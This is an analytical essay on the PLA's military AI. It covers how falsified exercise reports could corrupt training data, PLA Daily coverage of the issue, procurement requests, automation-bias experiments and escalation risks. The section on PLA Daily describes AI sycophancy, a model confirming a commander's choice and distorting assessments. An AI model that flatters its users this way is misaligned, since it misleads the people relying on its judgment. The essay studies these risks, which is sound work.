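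The evidence supports only part of this argument. Cases like the hidden gun pits show that people in the PLA make their units' training results look better for their superiors. But FPRI also makes a claim about intelligence on the enemy, for which it gives no example, and it names no AI system that the PLA has trained on censored reports. FPRI qualifies its argument with "may" and "if", and the evidence it gives is too limited to drop those qualifications.

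FPRI compares the danger to Russia's miscalculations in Ukraine. The comparison supports the claim that filtered reports can lead to a disastrous decision, but not that AI would make the problem worse. A model could help if its developers also gave it satellite images, foreign news and records of equipment use, because it might detect contradictions between these and the official reports, though those findings might still not reach Xi.

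### What Lim found in PLA Daily

The largest study of how the PLA discusses these problems in public is *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), by Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo. It draws on more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim's counts come from the about 57,000 articles that deal with AI, command or party control.

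Lim searched the full text of the articles for Chinese keywords and for phrases that appeared near each other. For example, an article counted as supporting the commander's final authority if it said that the commander decides or that humans bear final responsibility. Nobody read and sorted the articles one by one, and Lim did not use an automated classifier. The counts therefore measure how often the newspaper uses certain framings, not what each article argues.

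| Subject of the articles | 2018 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | not given |
| The human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | not given |
| AI together with training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 71 |
| "Data fabrication" (*shuju zaojia*) | not given | 6 | 24 |

PLA Daily articles that assert the commander's final authority became 3.4 times as common between 2018 and 2025. Much of that growth came from the newspaper's increased coverage of AI, since their share of all AI articles rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. But the newspaper kept making the point as it became more enthusiastic about AI. Lim found well over 20 operational arguments for the commander's role for each one based on party control, but warns that an operational argument can still serve a political purpose, such as protecting the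 standing of professional officers.

A commander with the final say can protect the PLA from bad data only with better information than the AI uses. If both rely on the same false readiness report, the commander will probably approve the AI's mistake.

PLA Daily discusses data quality in some technical detail. Around 340 of its articles connect AI with training data, sampling or data management. Some warn that skewed data could make a model direct fire at less important targets, or that a model trained on a narrow set of examples may score well in tests but perform badly elsewhere.

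Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 of the newspaper's articles a year. "Data fabrication" appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, eight times the rate of 2025. New CMC rules against fake combat readiness took effect at the start of 2026, so the increase may reflect a campaign against fabrication more than a sudden rise in it. The keyword count also doesn't separate military fraud from civilian fraud.

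Lim found well over a hundred articles in the newspaper that discuss both AI and data integrity. The main finding is that none of them raises the possibility that political pressure on officers to misreport could corrupt the data used for military AI. Lim searched for several combinations of terms for false reporting, pressure, training data and poisoned data, but the matching articles were about fraud in civilian statistics, tampering by an enemy or technical flaws in datasets.

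Several searches are enough to conclude that PLA Daily does not discuss the problem openly, but a keyword search could miss an article that made the point indirectly, as Chinese writers often do with sensitive subjects.

Lim offers two readings of this silence. The first is that nobody could publish the point, because the CMC's own newspaper will not print an article saying its chairman's purges encourage officers to lie. If so, the silence does not show whether people in the PLA see the problem. The second is that the PLA has not recognized the problem. Lim says open sources cannot settle which reading is right and does not rely on the second.

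The PLA's technical writers know that bad data produce bad models, and its leaders know that units fabricate results, so someone in the PLA has probably realized that fabricated results could lead to bad models. Lim argues that the silence about this problem does harm even if censorship is the only reason for it, because an army cannot debate a problem or spread a solution in a newspaper that isn't allowed to name the problem. Officers and engineers may still be able to discuss it in classified reports and closed meetings, which outsiders can't see.

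Lim also connects the danger to the removal of senior officers. Rob Pierce and Christopher Nye had already argued that the purges would inflate readiness reports and stop officers from giving honest assessments, leaving leaders misinformed. Lim extends their argument to AI. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has more reason to hide a failure, so an AI meant to make up for unreliable commanders may learn from those commanders' false reports.

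### Sensors and automatic recording

Lim thinks the problem affects some kinds of military AI more than others. Programs that recognize targets in images or track submarines learn mainly from sensor data, so inflated readiness reports affect them less. Decision-support systems are much more exposed if they draw on readiness assessments, supply figures and personnel records. These systems would also appeal most to leaders who distrust their officers.

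The PLA could reduce the risk of dishonest data by recording more of its training automatically. One Rocket Force unit used an AI examiner to judge soldiers' pull-ups in a year-end fitness test. According to PLA Daily, a corporal had done 12 when the system began to announce that his movements were irregular and would not be counted, and he asked for a review. A human examiner who knew him might have counted the irregular pull-ups.

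An air force system that interprets flight data automatically is a more useful example for AI developers. Pilots used to do this themselves, often late into the night. In July 2026 PLA Daily reported that the new system produces a report as soon as a flight ends, and that several aviation units are trying it out. The air force built it mainly to save pilots' time, but it also leaves them less room to describe a bad flight as a good one. The platform for telephone operators similarly logs each response to the millisecond.

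PLA Daily used the same Chinese phrase, meaning "nowhere to hide", in its articles about the pull-ups, the telephone operators and the Rocket Force brigade that used to score its exercises partly by impression. All three appeared after June 2026, when Lim's collection ends. They present AI as a way to fix sloppy or dishonest training and do not mention that dishonest training could make the AI worse.

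Automatic recording makes it harder to lie about what happened in an exercise, but it does not stop anyone from staging the exercise. If a timer had measured the howitzer crews that dug their pits early, its readings would have been accurate, but a model trained on them would have underestimated how long crews need to prepare their guns on hard ground. People also still decide what counts as a good result. In the air force's system, pilots enter the main parameters before they fly, and the software builds its grading standard from them.

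Exercises are harder to stage when the opponent can act freely, since a hidden gun pit is of little use once the blue force has driven the crew from its position. T2COM (2026), the US Army's training command, says the PLA now has opposing-force units at many levels, in some cases reportedly down to the platoon. But the data still depend on someone reporting the result, and when the armed police company in Zhejiang lost to a blue force, its soldiers expected the details to stay within the unit.

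### Whether punishment makes reports more honest

The PLA has been trying to stop falsification for years. Chan's *China's army infiltrated by 'peace disease' after years without a war* reports that inspectors were looking for false training data in 2018. Soon afterward Xi signed the PLA's first regulation on supervising training, which provided for inspectors and set out criteria for identifying malpractice, according to South China Morning Post's *China's military tackles combat readiness with new regulation*. In March 2024 He Weidong, a CMC vice chairman whom the party expelled the following year, attacked "fake combat capabilities".

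The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025) reports that the latest rules, issued at the end of 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and aim to eradicate fake combat capabilities. They also punish "erroneous political remarks" and failure to carry out the CMC's orders. PLA Daily did not publish the full details. Lim adds that the rules warn against false war preparation and "fabricated training results". The CMC would have little reason to forbid something it thought rare, so the rules are strong evidence that the leadership considers fabrication a real problem, though they don't show whether it has declined.

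Suppose an officer loses one point toward promotion for honestly reporting a failure, and five points for a false report, but only if inspectors discover it. An officer who cares only about promotion will lie if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. The CMC can discourage lying by increasing the penalty, and automatic recording can do so by making discovery more likely. The defeat list discourages it by reducing how much an officer loses for an honest report.

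The purges could make officers more or less honest about exercise results. Lim expects more lying because admitting failure has become more dangerous. But investigators who look into an officer's finances may also find false training records, which would make lying more dangerous too. Nobody outside the PLA can tell which effect is stronger.

Enforcement is also weak. China Leadership Monitor argues that the PLA's anti-corruption system is broken. The party has purged the political work and military prosecution systems, which were supposed to police the rest of the force, and has moved power to an opaque discipline inspection system. No outside body checks the inspectors' work, and they answer to leaders who want to hear that the campaign is succeeding, so they have a reason to underreport the fabrication they find.

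The PLA can, however, measure the honesty of its own reports in peacetime, which it cannot do for an enemy's behavior in war. It could send outside teams to repeat a random sample of exercises without warning and compare the results with what the units had reported. If units reported losing contact in 25 percent of exercises under jamming and the teams found 40 percent, developers would know roughly how far to correct the database. The teams would have to be willing to report bad results, and the PLA would have to keep their findings separate from decisions about promotion. The PLA has not said publicly whether it runs such checks on the data it uses to train AI.

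## Whether inexperienced commanders will rely on AI, and what analysts infer

False exercise data can mislead a commander only if the commander acts on an AI's analysis of them. Many analysts expect Chinese officers to rely on AI in this way because they lack combat experience. These analysts usually merge three claims: that China's leaders want AI to make up for weak officers, that the PLA is buying such systems, and that its officers will defer to them in a war. There is good evidence that the PLA is trying to buy these systems, weaker evidence about why, and almost none about what officers would do in combat.

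### What the PLA has asked companies to build

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found these requests by searching a larger set of procurement documents for keywords and using a language model to identify which documents concerned AI. The model also translated the requests, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves.

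Some of the PLA's requests were for decision-support systems. It wanted software that would use news, social media and business data to forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters. It also requested a system to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events", and another that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

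The 9,000 requests include ones for robots, virtual reality equipment and data services. The researchers did not count how many were for decision support, because many requests were vague or had several purposes.

A procurement request proves that some part of the PLA wanted a product and was willing to describe it in public, but not that a company built the product, that it worked, or that any commander has used it. Some of the documents are only notices that the PLA intends to buy something. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was asking for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell how far the PLA has adopted what it asked for. They also had no access to classified requests, which may well cover the most important command systems. Readers cannot easily check the study, because it does not cite the requests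 individually and they are no longer online.

The same researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), were more confident a month later in *China's AI Arsenal*, an article for Foreign Affairs. Drawing on three years of requests, they wrote that the PLA "is delivering", with drone swarms as their example. They also say Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battles in training. But they name no decision-support system that commanders use in operations, so the earlier study's more cautious wording is safer for describing command.

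### Whether weak officers are the reason

Both publications connect these systems to the quality of Chinese officers. The summary of the CSET study says that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The study's later discussion says only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them for this reason. Its source for the PLA's distrust of its officers is an essay that Bresnick published in Foreign Affairs in December 2024, rather than a procurement request. *China's AI Arsenal* says without qualification that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

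The PLA's distrust of its officers is well established, as its slogan of the "Five Incapables" shows. It is uncertain whether the PLA is buying AI because of this distrust, since it has other reasons to want the same software. Its sensors produce more information than its staff can read, and it wants to decide faster than its enemy. Kania finds that it also sees AI in command as a chance to challenge the military dominance of the United States and NATO.

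The PLA's interest in decision-support systems is little evidence that its officers are weak, because the United States, Israel and Ukraine use such systems too, and all three have recent experience of war. Suppose that a military with weak officers has a 95 percent chance of trying to buy such a system, and one with strong officers has a 90 percent chance. An analyst who first thinks the PLA is equally likely to be either, and then learns that it wants the system, should raise the estimate that its officers are weak only from 50 to about 51 percent. A request for software that commanders could not overrule, or for a version meant for units with poor commanders, would be much stronger evidence that the PLA wants to compensate for weak officers.

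Leaders may also distrust their officers' loyalty more than their skill, a motive that Nouwens raises. A leader worried about incompetence would buy software that gives field commanders better advice, while one worried about disloyalty would buy software that lets headquarters watch those commanders and make more of the decisions itself.

According to an article on the Royal Australian Air Force's website, China increasingly relies on AI to make up for the commanders it has purged. The purges may have made AI more attractive, but they can't explain where the interest came from. The CMC's Joint Staff Department called for AI in command in 2016, and the requests in the CSET study predate the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli.

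### What PLA Daily tells commanders

The PLA's official newspaper does not present AI as a replacement for commanders, and by Lim's counts it has asserted their final authority more often as its coverage of AI has grown. Lieutenant General He Lei said in 2024 that life-and-death decisions must stay with humans. The Takshashila Institution cites Wang Ronghui, a scholar formerly at a PLA engineering academy, who argues that winning still takes human initiative and creativity.

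In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could come to depend on technology and amplify biases in an AI's training data. According to Defense One, the newspaper called for training commanders to judge when to trust or overrule an AI. Simulations would include deception, and officers would practice spotting bad advice in wargames that combine people and machines. Later commentary proposed wargames in which instructors could see when an officer overrode an algorithm that was wrong and ask why.

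This is sensible training, but it works only when the instructors can recognize the wrong answer. They can plant a false report of an enemy battalion and see who catches it, but they can't do the same with advice about how Taiwan's army would respond to a landing, because they don't know the right answer.

In June 2026, the newspaper warned of a different danger, flattery by AI. According to Liu in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, it argued that a model that caters to its user can distort assessments, ignore alternatives and confirm a choice the commander has already made. The article said this could affect intelligence assessments and wargames as well as command.

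An AI that flatters weak commanders by agreeing with them would defeat the purpose of using it to help them. Suppose an officer choosing between two plans picks the better one 60 percent of the time, and an independent AI does so 80 percent of the time. When the two agree, they are right about 86 percent of the time (0.48 / 0.56). If the AI simply repeats the officer's choice, they are right only 60 percent of the time when they agree. An officer who believes such an AI is independent will be far too confident, and this overconfidence is greater for officers with weaker judgment.

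These articles are good evidence that the PLA officially recognizes both dangers, but they don't show how common either is or whether units have changed their training. Giving a human the final decision does not prevent over-reliance, since a commander who approves every recommendation still has formal authority.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

"Automation bias" is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. The opposite error, rejecting reliable output, is called "algorithm aversion". The largest experiment on both errors in a military setting included China.

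For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including about 1,000 urban residents of China. Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the airplane hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that some advisers had been through extensive testing and training and that others were still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

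Participants with a modest amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They had an estimated 25 percent chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI, compared with 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

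Participants who were less skilled at the task were also more likely to change their answers on the AI's advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got every round right.

These differences are fairly small, and very few participants were at the expert end of the scale. Only 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is not always a mistake, since someone who has misidentified an airplane should accept a correction. The study reports the pattern for all nine countries together, so it does not show that Chinese participants followed it.

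The study gives some support to the idea that novices trust machines more, but its novices were people who were bad at identifying airplanes or knew only a little about AI, and it did not measure combat experience.

### What the West Point cadets did

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy, West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9 percent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI.

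The cadets had been right in 77 percent of the practice rounds and the civilians in 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers. The cadets also knew more about AI. In the statistical analysis, neither advantage explained the gap. Possible explanations include military training, the kind of student West Point admits, and the three years between the two surveys, during which AI became far more familiar.

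Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there would be about 524 easy trials with advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the AI.

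Few if any of these cadets had been in combat, yet they resisted bad advice better than civilians of the same age, so people can learn to use an AI critically on this task without having fought. That is encouraging for the PLA, which can teach officers about AI and give them practice at checking its answers. Neither experiment tested whether combat experience also helps, which would require comparing veterans with other officers who had the same training. Surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow suggest that American cadets and military personnel trust AI in principle but are conservative about how to use and supervise it. But surveys of attitudes can't show how the same people would respond to actual advice from an AI.

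The cadets also gave more weight to advice from a better-tested adviser, changing their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent of the time when it was described as still in testing. The civilians showed almost no difference. The cadets' habit is a good one if the description is true, but a Chinese officer with the same habit who hears that a targeting program has passed hundreds of trials will trust it too much if those trials were mild or the records false.

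A long run of good results can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An AI that performs well in every peacetime exercise could therefore leave its users less prepared for its first serious mistake.

### From airplanes to campaigns

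Each airplane in this experiment had a correct identity, and in the easier rounds participants could see enough to work it out. In the harder rounds, the survey sometimes hid an essential feature completely, and Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias because nobody could check the advice. Like the participants in those rounds, an officer who receives a plan for landing on Taiwan has little way to check it.

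Accidents have happened both when crews trusted automated systems too much and when they ignored correct information from them. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because an automated system misidentified targets and crews had got used to leaving it on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system. At the time of both accidents, the American military had fought more recently than the PLA has now, though individual crew members may never have been in combat. A force's combat experience therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment about machines.

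The PLA's structure may also limit how far officers can defer to AI. Bresnick wrote for CEPA that centralized decision-making may make it harder for the PLA to use decision-support systems. The Washington Times (2025) reported a similar argument by Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, who thinks AI will worsen the problems of a system in which commanders share power with political commissars. A commander who needs a commissar's agreement and a headquarters' permission can't act on the software's recommendation alone. But the headquarters can still follow that recommendation, so centralization may only move reliance on AI up the chain of command.

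Fear of blame could make officers more or less likely to rely on AI. If superiors have approved a system, officers who follow it and fail have an excuse they would lack if they had overruled it. But PLA Daily says that the human commander bears responsibility, and officers who believe this have a reason to distrust the system or ask for instructions.

Low-ranking soldiers may face fewer restraints. The Takshashila Institution warns that in a fight they could come to rely on language models instead of the manuals they trained with in peacetime. Similar concerns exist about the US military. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that the language-model tools the Pentagon is adopting can weaken human thought and communication.

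This evidence indicates that some over-reliance on AI is likely, as it would be in any military. It doesn't show that lack of combat experience would make Chinese commanders more prone to it than others. Analysts still draw conclusions about war from the PLA's inexperience and its interest in AI, but their conclusions differ widely.

### Reliance that fails early in a war

One prediction is that the PLA will depend on its AI and the AI will fail when the fighting starts. FPRI comes close to this view, arguing that relying on filtered intelligence may make the PLA less able to adapt to real combat, because Chinese commanders have less freedom than Western ones to change a plan to suit conditions on the ground. The article on the Royal Australian Air Force's website also discusses growing reliance on AI together with data distorted by political pressure.

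For the prediction to come true, four things have to happen:

1. Commanders use the AI for decisions that matter.
2. The AI makes serious mistakes in war that it did not make in tests.
3. Commanders do not notice the mistakes, or notice but follow the advice anyway.
4. The damage is large before anyone can correct the system or stop using it.

Even if each of the four steps has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is only 24 percent. The second step has the best support, since exercises leave out much of what an enemy would do. Inexperience should matter most at the third step, because an officer who has never seen a modern battle may not recognize advice that makes no sense in one. But even a novice may notice that an AI has failed if it reports a missile battery destroyed and the battery then fires.

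The prediction is right about timing. The PLA would have the least real combat data at the start of a war, and its officers would not yet have seen the AI fail. After several weeks of fighting, they would have more data and would have seen some of the AI's failures, if enough of the force survived. This early inexperience is more serious in an invasion of Taiwan than in most campaigns, because a landing fleet that has sailed on bad advice is difficult to call back.

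### False confidence before a war

If AI trained on censored reports inflated China's estimate of its own strength, as FPRI fears, war would become more likely because leaders would expect to win.

An inflated estimate matters only if it changes the decision. In the earlier example of three brigades that must all stay in contact under jamming, missing failure reports raised the estimated chance of success from 22 to 42 percent. A leader who would attack only with at least a 70 percent chance of success would not attack at either estimate. If accurate records gave 60 percent and false ones gave 75, the same leader would attack because of the false records. FPRI offers no evidence of how close China's leaders are to such a threshold, or that they think in these terms.

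The argument also assumes that China's leaders believe good news. Xi has spent years punishing units for faking their readiness, so he has reason to discount what they report. He may be less suspicious of an AI's estimate, because it looks like a calculation rather than a claim from an officer who wants promotion. Staff who want to please a leader who favors an attack can also keep rewording their question to the model until its answer supports one. Bad data could therefore lead to war, but that depends on the judgment of a few people about whom outsiders know very little.

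### Caution about war and about AI

The opposite prediction is that a leadership that doubts its army will put off both going to war and delegating decisions to machines. Two sources supply parts of this argument, though neither makes a prediction about AI. China Leadership Monitor discusses a view that Beijing will not rush to use force, because the PLA can expect to keep modernizing and China therefore doesn't need to act before its military strength declines. Heath thinks the PLA focuses on upholding party rule rather than preparing for war.

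The evidence for caution about AI comes from articles by Chinese specialists that Bresnick studied. Many of these specialists had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war, fearing that it could start or escalate a conflict, kill civilians or attack China's own forces. But they wrote between 2020 and 2022, and in the next two years the PLA published thousands of requests for AI. Doubts about AI therefore did not stop the PLA from pursuing it. The PLA may still have taken their concerns into account, since a careful military would also order prototypes to test.

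The 1979 invasion of Vietnam shows that a Chinese leader can regard an inexperienced army as good enough for war. Deng sent the PLA in even though it had not fought a major war since the Korean War ended in 1953. But he chose a limited war against a much smaller neighbor, which was far less risky than an attack on Taiwan would be.

Leaders can also be cautious about AI without being cautious about war. They might refuse to delegate decisions to machines and still attack. They might also keep tight control in peacetime but give it up in a war, if jamming cut off forward units and left local software as the only source of quick decisions. The PLA would then be relying on AI in the conditions for which it had practiced least.

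### Escalation when outsiders cannot see how decisions are made

Yuan (2026) argues in *China and AI-Military Integration* that, whether or not the AI works, each side in a crisis will find it hard to judge what the other's AI decisions are based on or to predict what the AI will lead it to do. This adds to the uncertainty and makes the crisis less stable. Yuan focuses mainly on nuclear weapons, but also describes Chinese worries that AI will shorten decision time, make wrong assessments from poor data and be vulnerable to cyberattack.

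CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* summarizes Bresnick's finding that many Chinese specialists also worry that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war. Bresnick drew this finding from the same articles he used to study China's obstacles in military AI, so the two are not independent evidence.

In *China's AI Arsenal*, Probasco and colleagues describe how AI might misinterpret US signals. The PLA has asked for systems that interpret world events from large amounts of public information. If Chinese leaders come to depend on them, the United States may have to change how it sends signals. For example, if Washington moves an aircraft carrier toward Taiwan but privately tells Beijing that it will keep its distance, a system that uses only public reports will detect the carrier but miss the message. Probasco and colleagues add that militaries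 may flood social media with false signals to confuse an opponent's AI, which could cause unintended escalation.

A diplomat who knew about the private message could correct the system, so this danger also depends on how much Chinese leaders rely on it. The basic problem is older than AI. Foreign governments already can't see how Xi makes decisions, and leaders misread each other in many crises before computers existed. AI would make matters worse mainly by adding another hidden step and leaving less time to ask questions.

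Of these inferences, escalation through opacity depends least on the PLA's lack of combat experience, because it could happen between two militaries full of veterans. The long peace does add to the opacity, since no foreign government has seen Chinese commanders fight a modern war and can use that record to guess when they would overrule a machine. American analysts can learn a little by testing the models themselves. Some of the PLA's requests are for DeepSeek models, which anyone can run, so analysts can give one an imaginary crisis and see how it interprets the events. But they would lack the PLA's own data and instructions, and the test would not show whether a Chinese officer would believe the model's answer.
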